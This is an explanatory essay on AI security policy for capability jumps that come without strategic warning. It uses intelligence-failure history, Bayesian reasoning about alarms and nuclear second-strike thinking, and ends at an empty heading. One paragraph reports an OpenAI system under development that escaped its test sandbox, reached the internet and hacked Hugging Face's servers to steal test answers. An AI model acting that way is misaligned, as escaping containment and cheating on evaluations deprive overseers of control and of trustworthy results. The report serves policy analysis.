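# Designing AI security policy that does not depend on advance warning

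## What it means to plan without advance warning

Governments preparing for a rival's new weapon usually hope for strategic warning, which is notice, months or years ahead, that a rival is gaining a dangerous capability or preparing to act. Tactical warning is notice that a particular attack is starting or about to start. With artificial intelligence (AI), a number of analysts doubt that strategic warning will come at all, because a state or company can make its AI far more capable by improving software, with no visible change to the building where the work is done. Planning without advance warning means choosing measures that would protect a country even if strategic warning never came.

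The event to plan for is a capability jump, a rise in what a developer's AI can do that is large and fast compared with what others expected. Whether an advance counts as a jump therefore depends partly on observers' expectations. Any rival could make one. American writers on the subject mostly have China in mind, but for China and most other countries, the most likely source of a hidden advance is the United States.

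### What an outsider can see

A nuclear test scatters evidence across borders. After the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first nuclear device in 1949, American and British weather aircraft carrying paper filters collected radioactive samples over the following days and weeks. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman recalls this episode and expects no equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought.

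Nuclear programmes also need specialised facilities, which are a clear marker of their purpose. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI has no such marker, because its civilian and military uses blend so closely that a state can pass one off as the other. Inspectors who found a data centre would still have to work out what it was for.

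AI does have a physical side, because compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, takes chips, buildings and electricity. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, cites figures that put the training compute of today's largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010. Growth on that scale is hard to hide, so *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American project watch China through data centres' use of grid power, the flow of smuggled chips and lists of important researchers.

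An algorithmic breakthrough is a method of building or running AI that gets more capability from the same compute, and it may not show up in any of those figures. Pruet and colleagues describe one from autumn 2024, when OpenAI announced models that spend longer reasoning before they answer. Performance on many difficult problems rose at once, and chip counts would have given little reason to expect this. The method also made models harder to measure, because a model that fails a task with little reasoning may succeed when it has enough computing power to reason for longer.

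Jason Ross Arnold makes the same distinction in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Compute, chips and data centres are comparatively easy to track, while new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data are much harder. Arnold credits advances of this kind for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that surprised Washington in January 2025. Watching hardware can lead to false alarms or missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead when it was only preparing a national cloud service, or they might miss a powerful new architecture altogether.

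The chance that an advance goes unseen depends a good deal on the size of the project behind it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the work, and concludes that a determined intelligence service would most likely notice a large secret effort. A project taking a different approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is less confident that large projects would be noticed, and includes a covert state programme with secret data centres among the cases that inspectors would have to find.

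AI can also make the discoveries. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three authors with ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, compares the costs of human and AI research. Half a dozen mathematicians looking for a way to break codes might at best produce one promising idea a year, for about a million dollars. An AI system can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. They write that discoveries made this way inside a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" for an adversary to see from outside.

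Generous and colleagues add that any country would try to keep a strategic breakthrough secret, so the absence of public news should not reassure anyone. That is fair, but there would also be no news if there had been no breakthrough, so its absence cannot count as evidence for one.

### Five moments in a capability jump

An advance that is hidden at first may be discovered later. Splitting a capability jump into five moments is useful because every policy responds to one of them, even if only by trying to prepare for it.

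| Moment | What happens | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers find a better method | A few people in one organisation |
| Working internal model | The developer uses or tests a model with the new capability but has not released it | Its staff, perhaps its government, perhaps foreign spies |
| First covert use | Someone turns the model on a rival in secret, for instance to enter its networks | The user, and the victim only if it notices |
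| Public release | The developer sells access to the model or publishes it | Everyone |
| Visible harm | Damage occurs that outsiders can see | Everyone, though the cause may stay obscure |

An internal model is one that its developer uses or tests but has not released. Foreign governments have few ways to learn about one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says such models are harder to monitor than released ones and resorts to spies, leaks, whistleblowers and hacking. The developer's own government may be no better informed. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting by domestic companies and warns that a developer could otherwise train and even release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

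Covert use can go undetected for a long time. A state that launches nuclear missiles must expect satellites to detect the launch and forensic work to identify the culprit. Generous and colleagues contrast this with sophisticated cyberattacks, and with biological weapons that take effect only after a long delay, where the victim may never be sure who was responsible.

Public release comes in two main forms. A developer can let customers use a model over the internet while keeping its trained parameters, or weights, to itself. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies have been releasing increasingly capable open-weight models while the most innovative American laboratories prefer to keep theirs closed, as CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, notes. So a foreign laboratory can take many Chinese models apart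 on the day they appear, and has to study the leading American ones through whatever access their makers sell. (Beijing has some compensation. Arnold judges security at American laboratories to be lax, and Chinese laboratories the harder ones to infiltrate.)

The moments are not always clearly separated. Defense One (2026) reported that in April 2026 a limited group of technology companies received Mythos, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to find software flaws. Access had gone beyond internal testing, but the model was not yet public. The order of the moments can also change. In *The Thought*, Berlinski recounts how a system that OpenAI was still developing escaped a restricted test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to its test. The two companies needed days to trace the intrusion, and many experts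 at first suspected a foreign government. The harm came before any release and before OpenAI knew what its model was doing.

### Degrees of independence

A warning-independent policy is one that still gives protection when no strategic warning arrives or nobody acts on it. It may still need some information, as almost every policy does, so independence is a matter of degree.

Suppose a government decides in advance to test any powerful foreign model within days of its publication and to tighten its network defences if the results are bad. This rule requires no forecast of when the model will appear and no spy in the laboratory, but it does depend on the model being published. If the rival keeps the model internal, the rule never applies, however dangerous the model is. A rule triggered by the existence of a working internal model would apply earlier, but someone would have to find out that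 the model exists. Protections that a government keeps in place all the time, such as well-secured networks, don't depend on any of the five moments, though somebody has to pay for them beforehand and guess roughly what they should protect against.

A policy that does not depend on strategic warning can still depend on tactical warning. An automatic system that isolates a power station's computers when an intrusion begins needs no strategic warning, but it works only if it detects the intrusion, so it would fail against an attacker who got in undetected.

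The phrase "no warning" also covers three different failures, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody has the information that a warning would require, so better spying would not produce one. Generous and colleagues report that accuracy in predicting the shapes of the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32% between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, achieved within a few years. An analyst in 2015 who had read everything published on the subject would have had no sound basis for predicting that advance.

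Sometimes the information exists but decision-makers do not believe it. Rehman writes that some senior American officials doubted the evidence of the 1949 Soviet nuclear test and accepted it only after colleagues gave them corroborating intelligence. Collecting more intelligence helps in such cases only if the evidence was thin enough to make disbelief reasonable. A rule that commits a government to act once a stated condition is met may help more, though someone still has to agree that the condition has been met.

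Sometimes people get information and believe it, but too late to use it. How much warning they need depends on the response. A day may be enough to disconnect a network. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade, so a perfectly accurate warning five years ahead would come too late for either. Pruet and colleagues note that much of the argument over when far more capable AI will arrive is now between two years and ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

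### Whether a single moment would decide much

The best-known case for preparing comes from Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, who study the security effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee based on a paper with Predd, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers.

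The first of the five problems is that a "wonder weapon" could suddenly appear and give its owner a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from reaching a capability before anyone else. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting holes in enemy cyberdefences that one strike would leave the victim unable to launch a cyberattack in return. Another problem is a slower shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at different speeds. AGI might also coach non-experts in making dangerous weapons, or act as an independent agent beyond human control. Finally, the race to develop AGI could itself cause instability, because states may act on what they believe a rival has, even if they are wrong. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises a later talk in which Mitre stressed that progress on one problem could make another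 worse.

Only the wonder weapon problem really depends on suddenness, and it bears most directly on warning. In a recorded version of the testimony, Mitre asked for plans covering "technological surprise", in which China gets ahead. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd justify such planning without a forecast. They accept that timelines are uncertain and treat AGI as a credible possibility because assuming otherwise would leave the country with no ideas ready if it came.

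Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, draw a similar conclusion from history. The attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. They argue that officials could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms they might take. National security leaders should therefore be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

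This is a good argument for making plans, which cost little, but a weaker one for buying expensive defences, because it doesn't include an estimate of how likely a crisis is. The examples are also all crises that happened, and assuming the worst has misled governments before. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's less-than-cautious pace. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites their view and adds that Western observers have at times overestimated China's progress in AI.

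Other analysts doubt that any one moment will matter so much. Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb them often matters more than inventing them. Mitre concedes much of this in testimony, saying that the history of military innovation suggests adopting a technology matters more than being first to the breakthrough. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes AI as progressing "at a steady pace", and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on several fronts, which fits poorly with the idea of a single finish line. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and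 colleagues, doubts that even AGI could make a disarming first strike on a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, because the attacker could never test it in real conditions and the defender could respond with decoys and other delivery systems.

The gradual view is probably right about economies and armies as a whole, but it is less reassuring about surprise. Steady progress inside a closed laboratory can look like a jump to outsiders who see only the finished model. Pruet and colleagues also describe a "spiky" case between gradual and abrupt progress, in which AI has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. A rival with such an edge might do serious damage long before its economy or armed forces had absorbed the technology, and a government watching for general superiority could miss that edge.

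## Why warnings of surprise attack are often ignored

Governments have often missed dangers documented in their own files. Historians and political scientists have studied these failures since the 1960s, mostly by examining surprise attacks, and many conclude that the victims had plenty of evidence beforehand. If the same is true of AI, a country could watch a rival's laboratories closely and still be surprised.

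### Signals, noise and expectations

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, started this field with *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack of December 7, 1941. She separated signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger mass of reports that were irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009), she found that the United States had the relevant material but could not pick it out. The analysts were scattered among the armed services, which made this harder.

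Reports that now read like unmistakable warnings were also ambiguous in December 1941. A few did not even fit an air attack on Hawaii, and respectable evidence supported the wrong interpretations. The economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" in the book's foreword, which is excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018).

Noise explains why people fail to find the evidence, but some people find it and reject it. CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* attributes the failure largely to a "faulty stereotype" of Japan. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis writes that what people see in evidence depends strongly on what they expect and need to see. One of the book's epigraphs is from Sherman Kent, who chaired the CIA's Board of National Estimates and said that his analysts missed the Soviet decision to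 put missiles in Cuba because they could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake.

Relying on prior beliefs is usually sensible, because a report that contradicts a well-supported belief is more often wrong than the belief is. Jervis examined two American intelligence failures, the slowness to see that the Shah of Iran might fall and the false belief that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. He concludes that the analysts made real errors in both cases, but that correcting those errors would have made them less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different answer. At several points, their view fit the information better than the view that turned out to be true.

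### The 1973 war

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, the holy day of Yom Kippur. Israeli intelligence had ample signs of their intentions, but analysts read those signs through a theory they called "the Concept", which held that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group, classes both the war and Pearl Harbor as misreadings of signals (NIPP, 2025).

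An earlier false alarm had made things worse. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an attack was more likely than it later did in October, but none came. The political scientist Richard Betts reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility as a result and complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. In October he was right but could not persuade his colleagues. Early on the morning of the attack, a highly reliable agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that war would begin late that afternoon. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, the Israelis took this to mean six o'clock, but the attack came at two.

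In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), Michael Handel concluded from the war that more information does not necessarily prevent surprise. Handel also described what scholars now call his risk paradox. The riskier a plan looks, the less the intended victim believes it will be attempted, which makes the plan less risky.

In Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel, October 7, and the Theory of Surprise*, James Wirtz applies the paradox to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the invasion plan at least a year earlier, and in July 2023 an analyst reported that Hamas was training for at least part of it. Officers mostly accepted these reports as accurate but thought Hamas could not carry out the plan. They were picturing an attack on an alert Israeli army, and Hamas would have lost that fight.

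### How often an alarm would be right

Betts retells a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues told him war was coming, and every year he denied it. He was wrong only twice, but those two errors were the world wars, so his excellent record was useless. Rarity is also a problem for people who warn of such events, because even a good indicator will mostly give false alarms.

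Suppose that the chance of a dangerous capability jump by a rival is 5% in any year. An intelligence service has an indicator, perhaps some mixture of chip purchases, hiring and sudden silence from well-known researchers. It gives an alarm in 80% of the years that have a jump and in 10% of the years that don't. The figures are invented, but an indicator this good would please most agencies. Over a thousand such years it would perform like this:

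| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No jump | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

P(jump | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

An alarm raises the chance of a jump from 5% to 30%, so an official who dismissed every alarm would be right about 70% of the time. Dismissal could still be a bad policy, because a precaution that would work is worth taking whenever it costs less than about 30% of the damage it would prevent. If the indicator stays silent, the chance of a jump falls to a little over 1%.

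False alarms would still damage credibility. Elazar lost much of his influence after one false alarm. Alarms would come about once every seven years, and there is roughly an even chance that the first two would both be false.

Collecting more intelligence can help or hurt, depending on how it affects false alarms. If the service made its indicator more sensitive, so that it caught 95% of jumps but also went off in 25% of ordinary years, only 17% of alarms would be right. Catching every jump while leaving false alarms at 10% would raise the figure to just 34%. Halving false alarms to 5%, without improving detection, would raise it to 46%. If two independent indicators, each as accurate as the original, went off together, they would be right 77% of the time. But real indicators are seldom independent. For example, a large chip order for a civilian cloud service could set off several at once.

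The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. An official who put the yearly chance of a jump at 1% should give the original alarm only about a 7% chance of being right, while one who began at 20% should give it a 67% chance. The two could accept the same evidence and do the arithmetic correctly but still disagree, which illustrates Jervis's point about prior beliefs.

Waiting for more evidence would settle some of these disagreements but leave less time to act. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* describes the analyst's basic decision as whether to alert the leader now or wait to learn more, and says the choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving.

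### The pessimists' argument

Betts, Handel and Jervis differ in emphasis, but their work supports a common argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Evidence of a coming surprise is usually ambiguous, because the rival hides or disguises its preparations and true reports arrive mixed with false ones.
2. Nobody can interpret ambiguous evidence without prior beliefs, and experts' beliefs usually fit past experience well.
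3. A surprise is an exception to those beliefs, so even competent analysts will tend to explain away its early signs.
4. Serious surprises are rare, so most alarms are false, and false alarms cost the people who raise them credibility.
5. Leaders make the final decision, and they may reject a correct estimate because they are busy, committed to another policy or unwilling to believe it.
6. More collection brings in more noise along with the signals, and does nothing about the beliefs of analysts or leaders.

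More collection alone, therefore, does not prevent surprise.

Betts puts most weight on the fifth premise. *Surprise Attack* (1982), his study of mid-century cases, describes how Stalin had abundant warning of the German invasion of June 1941 but thought he could prevent it by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. Betts is also doubtful about reform. He finds that worst-case analysis, devil's advocates and reorganised agencies are each either impractical, given how little time leaders have, or create new problems while solving old ones. For instance, an office that always argues for the worst case will raise many false alarms.

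Gat (2024) writes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?* that every attempt at surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. But a list of attempts may leave out attacks that never happened because the defender was ready. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that if analysts predict a war and the attacker cancels it because surprise is lost, the analysts' success will look like a false alarm. Jervis concedes that studying only failures cannot establish what caused them, because the same factors may also be present in successes.

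The sixth premise is the most doubtful because it assumes that new information is always of the same kind as the old, when a copy of the enemy's orders is more useful than many rumours. Even if the argument is sound, the word "alone" in its conclusion leaves open the possibility that collecting intelligence might prevent surprise when somebody has arranged beforehand to act on it.

### Cases where warning worked

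The Forge, an Australian defence website, divides scholars of surprise attack into an orthodox school, which includes Betts, Wirtz and Handel, and a revisionist one. Ariel Levite, a revisionist, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987). Before Midway, American codebreakers learned where the Japanese fleet would strike and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and set an ambush. Levite concluded that Washington had no intelligence of that quality in December 1941, so Pearl Harbor was largely a failure to collect intelligence.

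Betts attacked Levite's book in a review, and Levite published a reply. Whether Washington had warning of Pearl Harbor depends largely on what counts as a warning. If only precise and reliable information counts, it had none, and the remedy was better intelligence collection. But Washington did have warnings, and failed to act on them, if vaguer signs count. The comparison between Pearl Harbor and Midway also has a weakness. The United States was already at war by the time of Midway, so nobody had to persuade Nimitz that Japan might attack.

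In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl studied both failures to prevent attacks and successes, including terrorist plots that the authorities stopped. This makes his work a stronger guide than a list of famous disasters. He found that warnings worked when they were specific and reached receptive decision-makers. Broad strategic warnings were fairly common but seldom enough. His finding suggests that intelligence collection is most useful when it produces details someone can act on.

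The American warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were specific and public. For months Washington released intelligence on Russian troops and plans, while Moscow described the movements as exercises. The forecast was right, yet Ukraine's government publicly played down the danger, and French intelligence thought an invasion would be too damaging to Russia, reasoning that is close to Handel's paradox. Western observers were then surprised by how well Ukraine fought, as Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and the American warnings were partly both, since they did not stop the war but gave allies time to prepare sanctions.

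### DeepSeek R1

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. Their main example from AI is DeepSeek R1, whose release in January 2025 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened, and the Hoover Institution's summary says that signs of R1 had been visible in them for months.

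According to the paper, officials missed it because they did not talk often enough with researchers in universities and companies, and because China-watchers assumed that a country short of advanced chips could not build competitive AI. Chinese engineers worked around the shortage partly by tailoring their software closely to the hardware they had, a decades-old technique that had fallen out of favour while computing power kept getting cheaper.

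On this account, R1 came as a surprise because people discounted evidence that conflicted with their expectations, much as Jervis would predict. The assumption about chips was understandable, since more computing power usually does produce better models. Arnold argues that R1 came from the kind of algorithmic advance that hardware monitoring misses. Both explanations can be true, since reading DeepSeek's papers might still have revealed the advance.

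"Visible for months" may still overstate what a forecaster could have seen. Langan Riekhof and Lin do not identify anyone who predicted R1's quality or release date, and signs of general progress are easier to recognise once their outcome is known. However, DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024 and a detailed report on the underlying model in December. An attentive official could have had several weeks' notice of something important, which is less than strategic warning usually means, and would have had less from a developer that published nothing.

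To catch such assumptions earlier, Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend appointing an official contrarian and forming "red teams" of scientists who work under a rival's constraints. Betts's doubts about devil's advocates apply to the contrarian, because busy leaders can learn to ignore one. Red teams look more promising because they would produce results, which officials would find harder to dismiss than another opinion. For example, engineers could try to build a strong model using only the chips available in China.

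### The Five Eyes warning

In April 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* quotes the warning: "The timeline is not years, it is months."

This was strategic warning, given in public by agencies whose job is to provide it, and by Dahl's standard it was the weaker kind. As Axios describes it, the warning covered a type of danger and a rough period, but no specific attacker or target. It gave a minister good reason to speed up work on network security, but no basis for deciding which system to disconnect or when. It is also hard to say what would have counted as a false alarm.

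The same article reports a later surprise, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model overtook leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which means building the parts of websites and apps that users see. More than a year after R1, a strong Chinese model could apparently still astonish people. However, a headline about shock is weak evidence of what intelligence officials expected, and front-end coding is not an attack capability.

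In *Strategic surprise in the 21st century*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Coyne, Bassi and colleagues (2026) attribute most modern surprises to "integration lag" after a warning arrives, meaning that institutions combine information and make decisions more slowly than events unfold. They write that Australian intelligence analysts had long seen China becoming more hostile, but in 2017 and 2018 the departments managing the relationship struggled to build this into their plans.

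Some of their remedies are organisational, such as a small unit to study how risks interact and performance targets for senior officials. Betts would expect these to fade with time. Other remedies don't require a correct forecast. Under these, the cabinet would agree beforehand who has the power to act in a major cyber incident, rehearse using those powers, and measure how long decisions and recovery take. Handel drew a similar lesson from the 1973 war, advising armies to plan on having no warning time.

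### How AI changes the problem

Several features of AI make disbelief more likely than in the military cases. An official can recognise troops on a border as a threat, but a new training method may mean nothing to an official who cannot judge it. There is also more noise. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that early reports of real breakthroughs are hard to tell from mistakes, and that many announced breakthroughs turn out to be hype. AI companies can make money from impressive claims, so officials have a fair reason to discount them, including the true ones. The most dangerous claims also sound the most like science fiction, so Handel's paradox can help a rival without the rival trying to deceive anyone.

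A leader's character can also affect whether warnings are heeded. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that authoritarian leaders with few institutional constraints are freer to act on biases such as overconfidence, and that new weapons, including AI, raise the risk of misperception. She writes mainly about the leaders of new nuclear powers. An authoritarian leader who had staked his reputation on his country's technological lead might be especially slow to accept that a rival had overtaken it.

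Other features of AI make officials less likely to disbelieve warnings. The hardest question in 1973 was what Egypt intended, and intentions can change overnight. By contrast, once a rival has released a model, testers can check whether it can break into a network. Model releases are also far more frequent than wars, so forecasters get regular feedback and officials can learn whose warnings to trust. A government whose own companies have built something similar has little reason to doubt that a rival could. These advantages are much weaker while a model remains internal, because they mostly depend on its release.

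Defensive action would also be less likely to make it hard to tell whether a warning was right. If an army mobilises, the enemy may call off its attack, and nobody can then be sure the alarm was justified. Strengthening networks does not undo a discovery in a foreign laboratory, so a warning that the capability exists may still prove right later. But a warning that the rival is about to use it would still be hard to confirm, because an attacker who finds the networks well defended may never try.

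AI could help analysts too. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using language models to generate scenarios and run war games in minutes instead of weeks. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts but not to end surprise, because the necessary data will often be missing or corrupted, adversaries will plant false signals, and leaders will still misread or politicise what they receive.

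Believing false warnings is also dangerous. In the Iraq case, analysts expected a threat and wrongly concluded that it existed. Governments embarrassed by R1 or Kimi K3 may overcorrect and treat every rumour from a rival's laboratory as a breakthrough. A government that already believes its rival is ahead, as Beijing might believe of the United States, would be prone to the same error. In the arithmetic above, this error amounts to raising the starting estimate, which makes each alarm more believable but no more accurate.

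## The nuclear second-strike model applied to AI

American nuclear planners in the 1950s also had to prepare for a surprise attack without relying on warning, because tactical warning of Soviet bombers or missiles might be false or never come. Over about a decade, they built forces that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Several writers on AI want to adapt that solution. The best-known competing proposal is for states to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds, which requires them to know how far the project has progressed.

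### From warning to survival

In the early 1950s the United States relied on the bombers of Strategic Air Command, many of them at overseas bases close to the Soviet Union. RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter led a study that found a surprise attack could destroy much of this force on the ground. The Air Force brought many of the bombers home and kept the foreign bases mainly for refuelling.

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Wohlstetter attacked the common belief that two nuclear powers automatically deter each other. A country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one, and the number of weapons it has beforehand is a poor guide to whether it can. One obsolete bomber with an old atomic bomb might destroy many modern jets and missiles on the ground. He also mocked what he called "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", which assumed that Soviet bombers would fly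 over the Arctic through the American radar line and give plenty of warning, when a sensible Soviet planner would look for an attack that gave almost none.

A retaliatory force had to clear six hurdles, and failure at any one made success at the others worthless. It had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters.

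Planners had three main ways to help weapons survive, and Wohlstetter saw limits to all of them. One was dispersal, which spreads weapons over many bases so that the enemy needs more bombs. But a bomber squadron with its tankers and equipment might cost half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could destroy it might cost about $16 million. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. The journalist Richard Rovere had suggested that ten old bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were kept at ten separate points in the strongest shelters, the chance of a bomber surviving such an attack was about one in a million.

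Hardening means protecting a target so that only a very close hit destroys it. By Wohlstetter's figures, five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. Good blast shelters would raise the number of weapons needed to about 60, and deep rock shelters might raise it to over a thousand.

Polaris submarines, then under development, seemed most likely to survive because they could move and hide. But commanders would have more trouble getting orders to them, and their small warheads would do less damage to sheltered targets. The United States eventually kept a mix of bombers, submarines and missiles in hardened silos, so that a single Soviet technical advance was unlikely to defeat all three.

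Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to the essay, accepted that only weapons that survive a first strike count, and concluded that the deterrent had to be "overwhelming". Arguments about survival can justify almost any amount of spending unless someone states how much must survive.

### Riding out an attack or launching on warning

Ride-out means absorbing a surprise attack and keeping enough capacity to respond, instead of acting on a warning. The main alternative for a nuclear power is launch on warning, which AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* defines as retaliating on sensor data before anyone has confirmed that a nuclear weapon has landed. This policy lets a government use weapons that the attack would otherwise destroy, but a computer fault could lead it to start a nuclear war.

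Two American false alarms show how that might happen. On November 9, 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without him on board. On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar made the screens show incoming missiles again, in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines.

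In both cases, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no attack and called off the alert. They could afford to check partly because the United States had missile submarines at sea, which would probably have survived a real attack. (Washington also kept the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, so it never depended on ride-out alone.)

The bomber crews' response was also easy to reverse. Wohlstetter describes how the Air Force could send bombers off on a doubtful warning, with orders to turn back unless told to continue. Nobody could reliably recall a missile, so firing one required much clearer evidence. The same distinction is useful for AI. A ministry that disconnects a database because of a false alarm can reconnect it the next day, but it cannot take back an attack on a foreign data centre.

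### Plans for riding out an AI surprise

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies this kind of Cold War thinking to AGI. Frelinger and Mueller argue that an all-out race, driven by hopes of a lasting first-mover advantage, would be dangerous for the United States. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes.

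Those two measures depend on warning to different degrees. A country can protect its data centres, power supplies and researchers without knowing what its rivals have achieved. To counter a new weapon, it has to learn what the weapon does, though it might learn that only after the first attack.

An anonymous critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), describes more of the plan, including a new response agency and a national intelligence centre for AI. It objects that Frelinger and Mueller doubt anyone could detect a rival's approach to AGI, yet expect the centre to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because testing a weapon usually leaves more traces than developing a model inside a laboratory, and the protected data centres would remain if the intelligence centre failed. The critique's doubts about cost are stronger. It reports that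 the plan is presented as relatively cheap, but spare facilities and hardened sites take money and engineers away from a competitive industry.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also gather more intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The strategy centres on resilience across society, from dispersed AI facilities to better protection for civilian infrastructure. If a rival made a hidden capability jump, the intelligence and perhaps the investment would already have fallen short, and the United States would have to rely mostly on resilience.

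Karl Mueller's earlier essay, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes three ways to discourage an attack on a country's AI industry. Denial uses interception, concealment, hardening and spare capacity to make an attack look unlikely to succeed. Punishment threatens retaliation. Reassurance makes peace more attractive, for instance through openness or shared technology. Mueller also applies all three to China, which has its own reasons to fear an American attack.

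Denial needs the least information, but its burdens, including slower AI progress, come before any attack, and one neglected weak point can undermine the other defenses. In the United States, private companies own most of the facilities, and Mueller expects them to resist measures they consider unnecessary. Denial is also less effective against cheap attacks. Invasions are expensive, so an army that expects to fail usually won't attempt one, but a hacker can keep trying.

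Punishment requires no advance warning, but the victim must find out who attacked, which may be impossible after sabotage or a cyberattack. Reassurance works only if the rival believes it, and it can conflict with denial, since one way to reassure a rival is to leave one's own AI facilities open to attack.

### What dispersal buys

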